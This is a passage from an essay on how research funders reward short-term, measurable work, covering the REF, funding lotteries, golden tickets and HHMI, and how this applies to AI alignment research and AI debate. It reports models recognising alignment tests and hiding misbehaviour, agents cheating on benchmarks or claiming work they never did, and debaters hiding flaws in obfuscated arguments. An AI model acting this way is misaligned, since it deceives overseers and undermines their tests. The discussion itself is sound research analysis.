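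In the earlier example, B was the better choice because its success was worth 40 times as much as A's. But a four-star grade is worth only four times as much as a three-star one, so B would need a chance of success above 22.5% to remain the better choice. A plain count of papers would favor B even less, since its one paper would count no more than A's. Real departments have other reasons to want a great discovery, such as the grants and students it attracts, and a failed project often produces a few respectable papers. The REF also gives separate credit for research that has had effects outside universities. Even so, the grades limit how much credit a paper can receive, however carefully assessors read it.

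### Reforms and retreats

Two international agreements are meant to reduce institutions' reliance on numbers when they assess research. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) recommends that funders and universities not judge a paper or its author by the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations to the journal's recent articles. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which formed around a 2022 agreement, promise to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgment, with peer review at the center and indicators in a supporting role.

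Baccini and colleagues' findings give a reason to doubt that indicators meant to play a small supporting role will stay in it. Italian candidates who passed the thresholds still had to satisfy a committee of five referees, and the system used several indicators, as reformers usually recommend, but scientists apparently still chased the indicators. The agreements also don't change deadlines, so DORA would not have given the theory team more time, though it would have helped a good paper in an unfashionable journal. They also give more power to expert reviewers, who marked down novel proposals at Harvard.

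Britain has moved further toward written argument. The REF 2029 team published its final rules on November 11, 2026, and submissions are due in November 2028. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029* (2026) reports that the four main panels, each covering a group of disciplines, agreed on common criteria for the first time. The part of the exercise that assesses how universities support research changed most. According to Haldane's *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?* (2026), the original plan was a tightly defined questionnaire about "demonstrable outcomes". Universities and their subject units will instead write statements of 10,000 words, with the university's own statement worth 60% of the score for that part.

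A university can use a long statement to explain why it supports slow or uncertain work, which a questionnaire about outcomes might not allow. Long statements also favor universities that can afford good writers. Like debate judges, the panels will have to decide how much of each account to believe, but they will have no opponent to point out what a university has left out.

Australia and New Zealand have stopped running large national assessments. Australia stopped using publication counts to distribute its research block grants in 2017. Its national assessment, Excellence in Research for Australia, used citation data in some fields and peer review in others. In 2022 the government cancelled the next year's round and asked for a more data-driven replacement, but an official review in 2023 advised against relying on metrics alone.

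*The Impact on Research Quality of Performance Based Funding* (2018) explains that New Zealand's Performance-Based Research Fund asked panels to grade individual researchers. The government canceled the round planned for 2026. Panels take a great deal of academics' time, so a government that wants to save money may return to counting, whether or not counting is better. Counting also costs money. Central Queensland University told an Australian review that it spent more on collecting and checking its publication data than the publications earned.

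### How far the comparison with debate goes

National assessments support one part of the case against judging research by argument. When a verdict affects people's prospects, they can learn within a few years what produces a good one. Italian scientists did so although each could experiment only with their own career. An AI debater in training can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that win, so it should find a judge's weaknesses much faster. The growing share of articles in British submissions suggests that the problem remains when people read the work instead of relying on a count.

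The comparison fails because a REF panel grades finished work, while a debate judge, like a grant reviewer, has to value a direction before anyone has proved anything. If the theory team succeeded, the panel could read the theorem, and the team's long odds five years earlier would no longer matter. A single debate about the next five years also has no recurring deadline, so evidence that the REF shortens horizons is little help in predicting whether the judge would reject the theory team.

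If she believes success would be worth 40 units, she can also count all 40, whereas the panel can't score above four stars. She could lose that freedom in training if the developers rewarded her for picking projects that met their targets within a year.

The REF also allocates money differently from a debate. A debate would choose directly between the benchmark team and the theory team, while the REF gives a block of money to a university, which could use the income from the benchmark team's papers to support the theory team. Someone at the university would still have to choose to do that, perhaps after hearing both teams argue for the money.

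The foundation could imitate the REF by rewarding theories only after they had proved useful, so it would not have to judge promises. But the theory team would need to find its own money for the first five years. If those years cost $1 million and the chance of success was one in twenty, the reward would have to exceed $20 million for the team to gain on average.

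## Do funders that tolerate failure get better research?

A funder that can't predict which risky projects will succeed can still decide how long to wait for results and how to treat researchers who don't produce any. If researchers favor short-term work because of their incentives, a funder that waits longer and forgives early failure should get different research, even if its panels still choose whom to fund by argument.

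### Paying for late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how an employer should pay a worker to encourage him to try new methods. In each of the model's two periods, which could be years, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do nothing. On a first try, the new method is less likely to work than the conventional one. If it works, the worker concludes that it is probably better and uses it again. If it fails, he goes back to the conventional method and has lost only a year.

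Let p be the conventional method's chance of success, q the new method's chance on a first try, and s its chance on a second try if the first one worked. Starting with the new method produces q + qs + (1 − q)p successes on average, while two years of the conventional method produce 2p. The new method is therefore worth trying if

q ≥ p / (1 + s − p).

Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Then q is 0.4, s is 1 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the worker should try it. He can expect 1.1 successes in two years instead of 1.0. With more years ahead, he could use a good method for longer, so worse odds would be acceptable.

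A bonus for success in the first year would discourage the researcher from trying the new method, because it has only a 40% chance of succeeding that year and the conventional method has 50%. A bonus for success in the second year would encourage him to try it. If he starts with the new method, his chance of success in the second year is 70%, because he will either have a method that always works or return to the conventional one, which works half the time.

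Manso also found that the employer should pay less to someone who succeeds and then fails than to someone who fails twice. The same example shows the reason for this seemingly perverse result.

| First year, second year | Chance if he starts with the new method | Chance if he uses only the conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 40% | 25% |
| Failure, success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, failure | 30% | 25% |
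| Success, failure | 0% | 25% |

Here, an early success followed by a failure proves that the worker never tried anything new. But the employer has to be careful about rewarding two failures, because a worker who did nothing would probably also fail twice.

The worker must also be able to rely on the employer's promise of later pay, and he needs to learn promptly whether the new method worked so that he knows when to abandon it. So tolerating failure, in Manso's sense, still requires checking for it. The threat of dismissal can help or hurt, since it stops the worker from idling but also pushes him toward the conventional method.

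### The lemonade experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, color and price. A letter from the previous manager recommended the business district and a recipe that sold fairly well there. The best location was outside the school, but only with a different recipe and a lower price. People who moved there and changed nothing else would therefore do badly at first.

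The researchers randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes:

| How participants earned money | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended after round 10 if profits were too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a $2.50 payment if the game ended early | 65% |

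People on a fixed wage lost no pay when they failed, yet they found the school less often than people whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. They were also less systematic, with only 55% keeping careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the other group. Tolerating failure apparently works better when people are also rewarded for eventual success.

The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of the late reward. Ederer and Manso set the profit threshold at a level people could reach by following the old manager's advice, so the threat mainly affected those who explored. A payment of $2.50 offset more than half of the loss.

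Nobody in this experiment had to persuade anyone, so the differences came from pay alone. However, the researchers designed the game so that exploring was the right choice. If the business district had been the best location, the patient scheme would have encouraged people to waste time exploring. Participants also learned their profits after every round in a session of about an hour, whereas the theory team might wait years for comparable feedback.

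### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, offers scientists something close to Manso's scheme. It appoints them for five years at a time and lets them change projects as they like. The first review is fairly lenient, and those who fail a review get two more years of declining support. Scientists on standard NIH grants must state their plans in advance, face reviews more often and may lose their funding abruptly.

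*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Because the prizewinners were not perfect matches, the researchers gave more weight to those whose earlier records suggested a higher chance of an HHMI appointment. They also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that a constant difference in ability would cancel out.

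The HHMI appointments were associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Their research also moved in new directions. Its keywords were newer and overlapped less with those of their earlier papers, and a wider range of journals cited it.

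The obvious rival explanation is selection, since HHMI may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work and would have done it anyway. The adjustments can account only for what appears in a scientist's record, but HHMI's reviewers may also have known about promising unpublished results.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the investigators also had more flops, whereas we would expect a rising star to have fewer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share in the top 1% rose by about 41%. Those figures fit a group of unusually able people rather well. The change of topics is better evidence that HHMI changed what its investigators did, because talented scientists can succeed without changing topics.

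Even if selection explained none of the difference, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of HHMI's patience from the effects of its money and prestige. The European Research Council's generous five-year grants did little to make winners' work more novel, so money and time may not be enough. Renewal decisions may matter more. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Azoulay and Greenblatt in which NIH renewal panels appeared to penalize investigators who changed direction.

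The HHMI study is still the clearest evidence that a funder's rules can increase exceptional work. But it concerns what happens after selection, so it gives little guidance on how to choose between the benchmark team and the theory team.

### Choosing people instead of projects

Most funders that want riskier research have kept their review panels and changed the instructions. *Evaluation practices in the selection of ground-breaking research proposals* (Luukkonen, Stampfer and Strassnig, 2015) reviewed special schemes at seven funders, including HHMI, NIH and the European Research Council. All but one used peer review, and the procedures generally required reviewers to agree. Luukkonen and colleagues considered this an obstacle to unusual ideas. Adding reviewers can make it worse. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of at least one objection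 is 49% with three reviewers and 74% with six.

Other funders have replaced the panel's agreement about a project with, for example, the applicant's record, one manager's judgment, a lottery or a single reviewer's enthusiasm.

HHMI relies on the applicant's record, and ordinary panels may do so more than they admit. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment by the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. A random half of the panelists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and one paragraph about the research. Withholding the full proposals did not detectably change the rankings.

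If this is typical, a detailed case for a project has less influence than applicants hope, at least when reviewers can see who is applying. A funder that openly chose people rather than projects could spare applicants and reviewers the long proposals, but it would favor people who already have impressive records. It would probably not have helped Katalin Karikó in 1995, when her university considered her unproductive.

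### Program managers

A funder can also let one person choose which projects to fund. DARPA gives its program managers this power, as do civilian agencies modeled on it, including the US health agency ARPA-H and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A manager still hears applicants make their case, but she doesn't need to persuade a committee.

ARPA-E, the American version for energy research, is another such agency. Wang describes a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, who found that its program directors favored proposals that divided the reviewers and proposals the reviewers had called creative. The projects they chose performed about as well in the short term as others. This suggests that the directors took more risks than a panel would have, without obviously worse early results. But the case for funding a risky project depends on what it achieves much later, which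 short-term performance can't show.

Managers who choose projects at their own discretion are hard to hold to account. Suppose a good manager picks projects with a 5% chance of success and a poor one picks projects with a 1% chance. After 20 projects, the good manager has a 36% chance of no successes and the poor one has an 82% chance, which is only about 2.3 times as high. A superior who fired everyone with no successes would lose many good managers, and the rest would learn to pick safer projects.

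If results reveal so little, a manager can also favor friends or fashionable topics for years before anyone can prove it. Concerns about slanted choices have already arisen over the Laude Institute's Moonshots program, in which a committee chooses. A technology investor founded the institute, and the program combines industry money with $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the permitted topics lean toward what industry wants.

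Despite its name, Moonshots also has a short horizon. The committee picks eight teams, gives each $250,000 and six months to develop its project, and holds a "Demo Day". The teams then compete for $10 million over several years. The benchmark team could have a better score to show by Demo Day, while the theory team would have to describe what it hopes to achieve.

### Partial lotteries

A lottery removes favoritism from the final choice, although reviewers usually decide who may enter. One reason to leave some of the choice to chance is that panels are often inconsistent near the cutoff. In one Australian competition that Wang describes, 59% of the 620 winning applications would sometimes have lost with different reviewers.

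The Volkswagen Foundation tested a lottery in its Experiment! program, which offered up to €120,000 for risky projects in science and engineering. From 2017 it worked as follows, according to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*:

1. Staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120.
2. A jury, which didn't know who the applicants were, removed the unsuitable proposals and chose the best 15 to 20 for funding.
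3. All the suitable proposals, including the jury's favorites, went into a drum.
4. Officials drew as many again and funded those too.

About 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and the two groups produced similar numbers of patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that the groups also had similar effects on researchers' later funding and careers. The jury's extra effort to find the best of the suitable proposals apparently made little difference that the evaluators could measure.

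However, whether a project produced a publication is a crude test for a program meant to find breakthroughs. If 10% of the jury's projects were breakthroughs, compared with 5% of the others, a group of 60 would contain about six instead of three, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The US stimulus law of 2009 made another rare comparison possible by allowing NIH's heart institute to fund 165 grants that had missed the usual cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. Wang reports that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars, though the extra grants were smaller and shorter. Together with the German results, this suggests that funders lose little on ordinary measures by supporting proposals somewhat below the cutoff. Neither comparison included proposals that reviewers considered hopeless.

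Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small grants by lottery among applications that meet a quality threshold, which about 60% do. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the number of applicants rose by about 70%, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it doesn't yet know how the research has turned out.

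Lotteries may become more attractive as AI makes persuasive proposals easier to write. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that only about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in previous years. They attribute this to AI-assisted writing, which lets applicants polish a proposal without improving the science. If nearly every proposal looks excellent, reviewers are choosing almost at random and taking much longer than a lottery would.

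The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores what reviewers know. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund one and reject another that is clearly better. In the earlier example of twenty directions, the foundation funded a measurable one nearly every year. A lottery would fund speculative directions half the time, but the average value of the winner would fall from about 1.8 units to 1.0. A funder can limit this loss by funding the clear winners first and drawing lots only among proposals close to the cutoff, but this helps a speculative proposal only if it comes close to the cutoff.

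### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program one golden ticket since 2017, and NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. Reviewers would often have reason to use one. In part of a Swiss competition, 53 of 239 unsuccessful proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them good enough to fund.

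The idea assumes that a lone supporter has seen something the others missed, but she might just have made a mistake, which averaging the panel's scores would correct. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that ICLR, the machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared several ways of choosing which of them to add if the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. One was to pick papers with a large gap between the highest score and the next highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. On this measure, a paper with scores of 8, 3 and 3 would rank well above one with scores of 5, 5 and 4, although both average 4.7.

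The table compares the papers' citations over about two years with those of papers drawn by lottery. A one-point gain is a rise of one percentile in that year's citation ranking.

| How to choose among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | -0.3 to 4.3 |
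| One unusually strong supporter | -1.1 | -3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers with one strong supporter was no better than a lottery, while choosing the runners-up was clearly better. Papers with a high single score did well mainly because they also tend to have high average scores. Their advantage disappeared after Wang adjusted for the average.

This is a serious problem for the usual argument for golden tickets, but the test is itself short-term. It uses two years of citations, which would miss the sleeping beauties entirely. Percentiles also have a ceiling, like Britain's four-star rating, so a paper that changed its field would barely outscore one that was merely popular. Supporters of golden tickets hope for a few enormous successes, and Wang notes that his averages don't rule those out. He also had to infer reviewers' enthusiasm from their scores, whereas a reviewer with only one ticket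 might save it for a proposal she had special reasons to believe in. He couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

Villum's experience can't yet show whether funders that tolerate failure get better research. According to Wang, the published 2026 study of its scheme relied on interviews and surveys about how risky grantees thought their work was. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, warns that few projects win only because of a ticket, so collecting enough cases for a statistical evaluation will take many years.

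Feliciani also describes a choice about timing. Reviewers who use their tickets before the panel meets may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. If they wait until after the discussion, they know which proposals need help, but they may be afraid to use a ticket once they learn that everyone else dislikes the proposal they wanted to save.

A reviewer can also use a ticket to favor friends or pet theories. Feliciani suggests asking for a written justification, which seems sensible but would bring back some of the pressure to pick whatever is easiest to justify.

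### When to stop

Luukkonen and colleagues cite a 2013 argument by Wagner and Alexander that a 10% success rate in NSF's former program of small exploratory grants was too high, because it suggested that NSF had avoided risk. By that standard, a funder of high-risk research should expect more than 90% of its projects to fail. But a bad program can then cite its failures as evidence that it took risks.

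Funders also have to stop projects that aren't working. In the earlier example, stopping projects like direction B at the first failed step raised the return on five years of funding from 2.0 units to about 4.8. A funder patient enough to ignore failed steps would lose that gain.

But researchers who would lose their jobs for reporting a failed step have a good reason not to report it. The lemonade experiment suggests a compromise in which the funder ends the project but looks after the team. If the foundation paid each failed team for one more year while the team looked for a new problem, the return would fall to about 3.3 units. That would be worthwhile if the theory team would otherwise spend years defending a definition it had privately given up on.

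## Alignment research with and without benchmarks

Both of the foundation's applicants work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers disagree about much the same choice. Some model failures, such as flattering users or obeying harmful requests, have public benchmarks, but others have none because nobody has seen them yet or nobody knows how to measure them.

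### Problems that leaders understand

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that some safety work that looks useful may do harm. Dai thinks company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a powerful system while they know that safety problems they understand are unsolved, but they may release it despite problems that are obscure to them. Solving a problem that leaders understand therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. In Dai's view, making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then have a reason to wait. Many of his examples are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

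Dai calls a problem "legible" when leaders can understand it, whether or not outsiders can check the research on it. Any executive can see why a lying model is bad, so the theory team's problem is legible in Dai's sense even though outsiders can't check the team's research. His argument may even count against the team's work, since a reliable check for deception would remove one reason to delay a release.

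Whether solving well-understood problems does harm depends heavily on whether leaders would wait for the solutions before releasing a system. Suppose engineers will solve such a problem in four years, or in three with extra staff. Leaders wait for the solution with probability w; otherwise they release the system after three and a half years, whether or not the problem is solved. Suppose also that each year of delay before release adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving an equally dangerous obscure problem.

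If leaders wait, hiring the extra staff loses a year, which is worth 10 points. If they don't wait, the extra staff turn certain failure on the well-understood problem into certain success, which is worth 100 points. If w is the probability that leaders wait, hiring the staff does net harm only when 10w is greater than 100(1 − w), so w must be above about 91%. If a year were worth 50 points, the threshold would be 67%. Even below the threshold, the same people might do more good working on the obscure problem.

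Many of Dai's readers doubt that leaders would wait. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Competitors also push one another to release. If leaders ignore problems they understand, explaining obscure problems to them will achieve less than Dai hopes.

Another objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that a well-understood problem can be a stepping stone, since people may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai replies that more obscure problems may still be better to aim for. Other researchers think that starting with well-understood problems can lead research in the wrong direction. For example, training a model on human ratings fixes a lot of visible misbehavior but can also reward the model for merely looking well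 behaved.

It is also hard to tell which obscure problems matter. One critic suggested that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing a plausible disaster it could cause, the less likely it is to cause one. But as with a team that reports no results, the lack of a description is evidence only if someone has tried to produce one. To address this, the critic proposed recording how long people have spent trying.

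### Ten failures with benchmarks

AI agents can now do much of the research on failures that have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, hallucination and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each had three to five benchmarks, and the research went as follows:

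1. Five agents read a shared survey of earlier work, and each proposed a training method.
2. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on a benchmark's own questions.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.
4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean so that agents couldn't get a good overall score while neglecting one benchmark. For example, if a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This precaution seems to have been worthwhile, because improving only one benchmark score didn't produce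 results that generalized.

With several benchmarks, the results generalized. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehavior in almost all comparisons that used open-ended test conversations. This is good evidence that the agents weren't just tuning models to the tests.

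The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas and gave each person up to eight hours. They received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

However, the people couldn't use scores to revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was the top one of roughly 150. If every method were equally good and scores varied only by luck, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score only about 1.0 above. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

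In another experiment, more relevant to choosing a direction, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point, with 30 runs of each kind. When feedback arrives within hours, a bad starting point does little harm, so it hardly matters who argued for it. But people had already decided which failures to study and how to measure them, and those decisions are closer to choosing a research direction. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because public benchmarks could measure success.

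The agents mostly followed the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a model judge rated as sufficiently novel. The benchmark scores were as good or better. In the test conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are too few to show whether the agents' usual caution made their results worse.

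The larger limitation is that agents have no score to improve if a failure has no benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked for days, so each experiment on them is slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Failures without benchmarks

A company can improve a model's coding by training it, testing it and trying again, but it can't safely find out whether a very powerful model would turn against people by giving it the chance to do serious harm. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute conclude that alignment research has to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and that someone then has to judge what those proxies imply.

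They argue that alignment involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole effort is broad enough. If they are right, the foundation's judge is doing a task that people do badly, and a model trained on her verdicts would learn her mistakes.

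Bowkis and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on such a correction, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. The aether example supports the claim that people judging research directions can choose badly, but it doesn't show that they favor measurable or short-term work.

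Another of their points does bear on that. They describe ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), but that may all rest on the same assumption. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper halves the odds if the assumption is true. If the judge is sure of the assumption, ten papers lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

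| Next piece of research | Chance of scheming afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| An eleventh paper with the same assumption | 5.0% |
| A study that cuts doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% | 2.6% |

The eleventh paper is much easier to argue for because its advocate can point to ten successes with the same method. The study of the assumption is worth far more if it succeeds, but it may have no benchmark or agreed method. A judge who treated the ten papers as independent would think the risk was already tiny and see little reason to fund the study.

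### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, disagree about how soon their work should have to pass a test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then picks a "proxy task" on today's models to measure its progress.

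The team changed course partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress largely by how accurately a small number of parts could reproduce that activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a better score meant. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built with these tools would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

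So an ambitious direction can also have a precise metric that is little help in judging whether the direction is worth pursuing. The team tests a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince you that you had made progress toward the goal. That is a fair question for the foundation's benchmark team too.

Even a relevant test can stop working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. A funder who looked only at the 0% figure might have concluded that the problem no longer needed work.

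The DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. For open-ended exploration, it recommends at most one extension if researchers haven't found a proxy task. It concedes that this may sacrifice breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected work to support. But it expects that researchers already do too much undirected work, because many find it more appealing. Researchers could have this bias even if judges have the opposite one, toward measurable work. The team has no figures on how researchers divide their time.

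One of the DeepMind team's own examples is a project that a strict time limit could have ended too early. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern inside the model that seemed to correspond to the character. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the pattern would help the model resist manipulation. The DeepMind team thinks looser rules can work for Lindsey's group because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models.

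Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a method people understand is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a model using more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it requires training models specifically to be easier to understand.

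According to Gao, the strictest measures give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. They also have little reason to adopt a stricter measure if the result will look no more impressive than earlier work. A judge comparing proposals could make this worse, because 80% on an easy test is easier to defend to a board than 5% on a hard one, even if the 5% is the greater achievement.

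A critic of Gao's post replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because some hidden structure could always invalidate an explanation. But he still wanted the field to include this work.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks asking how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. He says Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If he is right, some of the bias arises before any debate, because researchers who expect to have to argue for their work's impact won't propose research of this kind.

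Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Neither researcher gave a count. Ngo's examples, like the stories about rejected Nobel laureates, also leave out the total number of comparable cases.

Ngo also suggested that AI researchers once tried to understand thinking, then put this aside to improve more legible metrics. That choice produced today's powerful models, so the measurable work succeeded, but it may show that a field can do extremely well on its metrics while neglecting another goal. Dai agreed that curiosity often leads to important discoveries, but said it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries him.

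### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI agents could shift the balance between research directions by making some much easier to pursue than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks.

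Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a different kind of test by Kapoor's group. The group gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do the research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

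The agent ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches. Some experts thought a system with tighter controls would avoid some of these problems.

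A larger test had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the papers met all the conditions. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

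Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts. The two checks covered different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But a separate program scored the work of Chen's agents, while Welleck's agents reported their own findings.

Lack of a metric can't be the whole explanation for the gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether frontier models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The researchers could measure success by comparing performance gains, yet the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Agents may be good at improving something in many small steps and much worse at finding a new approach, even when their progress can be measured.

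Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, not counting the GPUs, and $150 an hour for a human researcher. If agents could do the foundation's benchmark project for a tenth of the budget, funding it first would be an easy decision, because the rest could go to the theory team. The foundation might not have to choose between them. But a judge impressed by the agents' results might spend the rest on more agents for the same benchmark, where further gains are likely to shrink. Chen's agents were allowed to stop before their 48 hours were up if their scores leveled off.

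## Does AI debate penalize speculative claims?

When a research direction has no benchmark, its advocates have to rely on argument, often a long one. Long arguments expose one of the most serious weaknesses theorists have found in AI debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

OpenAI's experiments with human debaters revealed a problem that tighter rules didn't solve. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

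Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number, which is far harder than running the quick test.

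The trick also works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can defend each in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

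Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest arguments for two physics puzzles, and each reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If 30 such steps were independent, 99% confidence in each would leave only 74% confidence in the conclusion, and 96% in each would leave 29%. A judge who distrusts every long argument of this kind won't be fooled by the dishonest ones, but she will also reject honest arguments for long plans.

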